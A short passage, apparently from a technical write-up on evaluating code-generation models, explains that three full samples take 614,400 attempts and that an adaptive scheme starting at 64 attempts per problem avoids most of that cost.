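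The three full samples take 614,400 attempts. Developers can avoid most of these by starting with 64 attempts per problem and continuing only on the problems a model has not solved, since one sound solution is enough to count a problem as solved.
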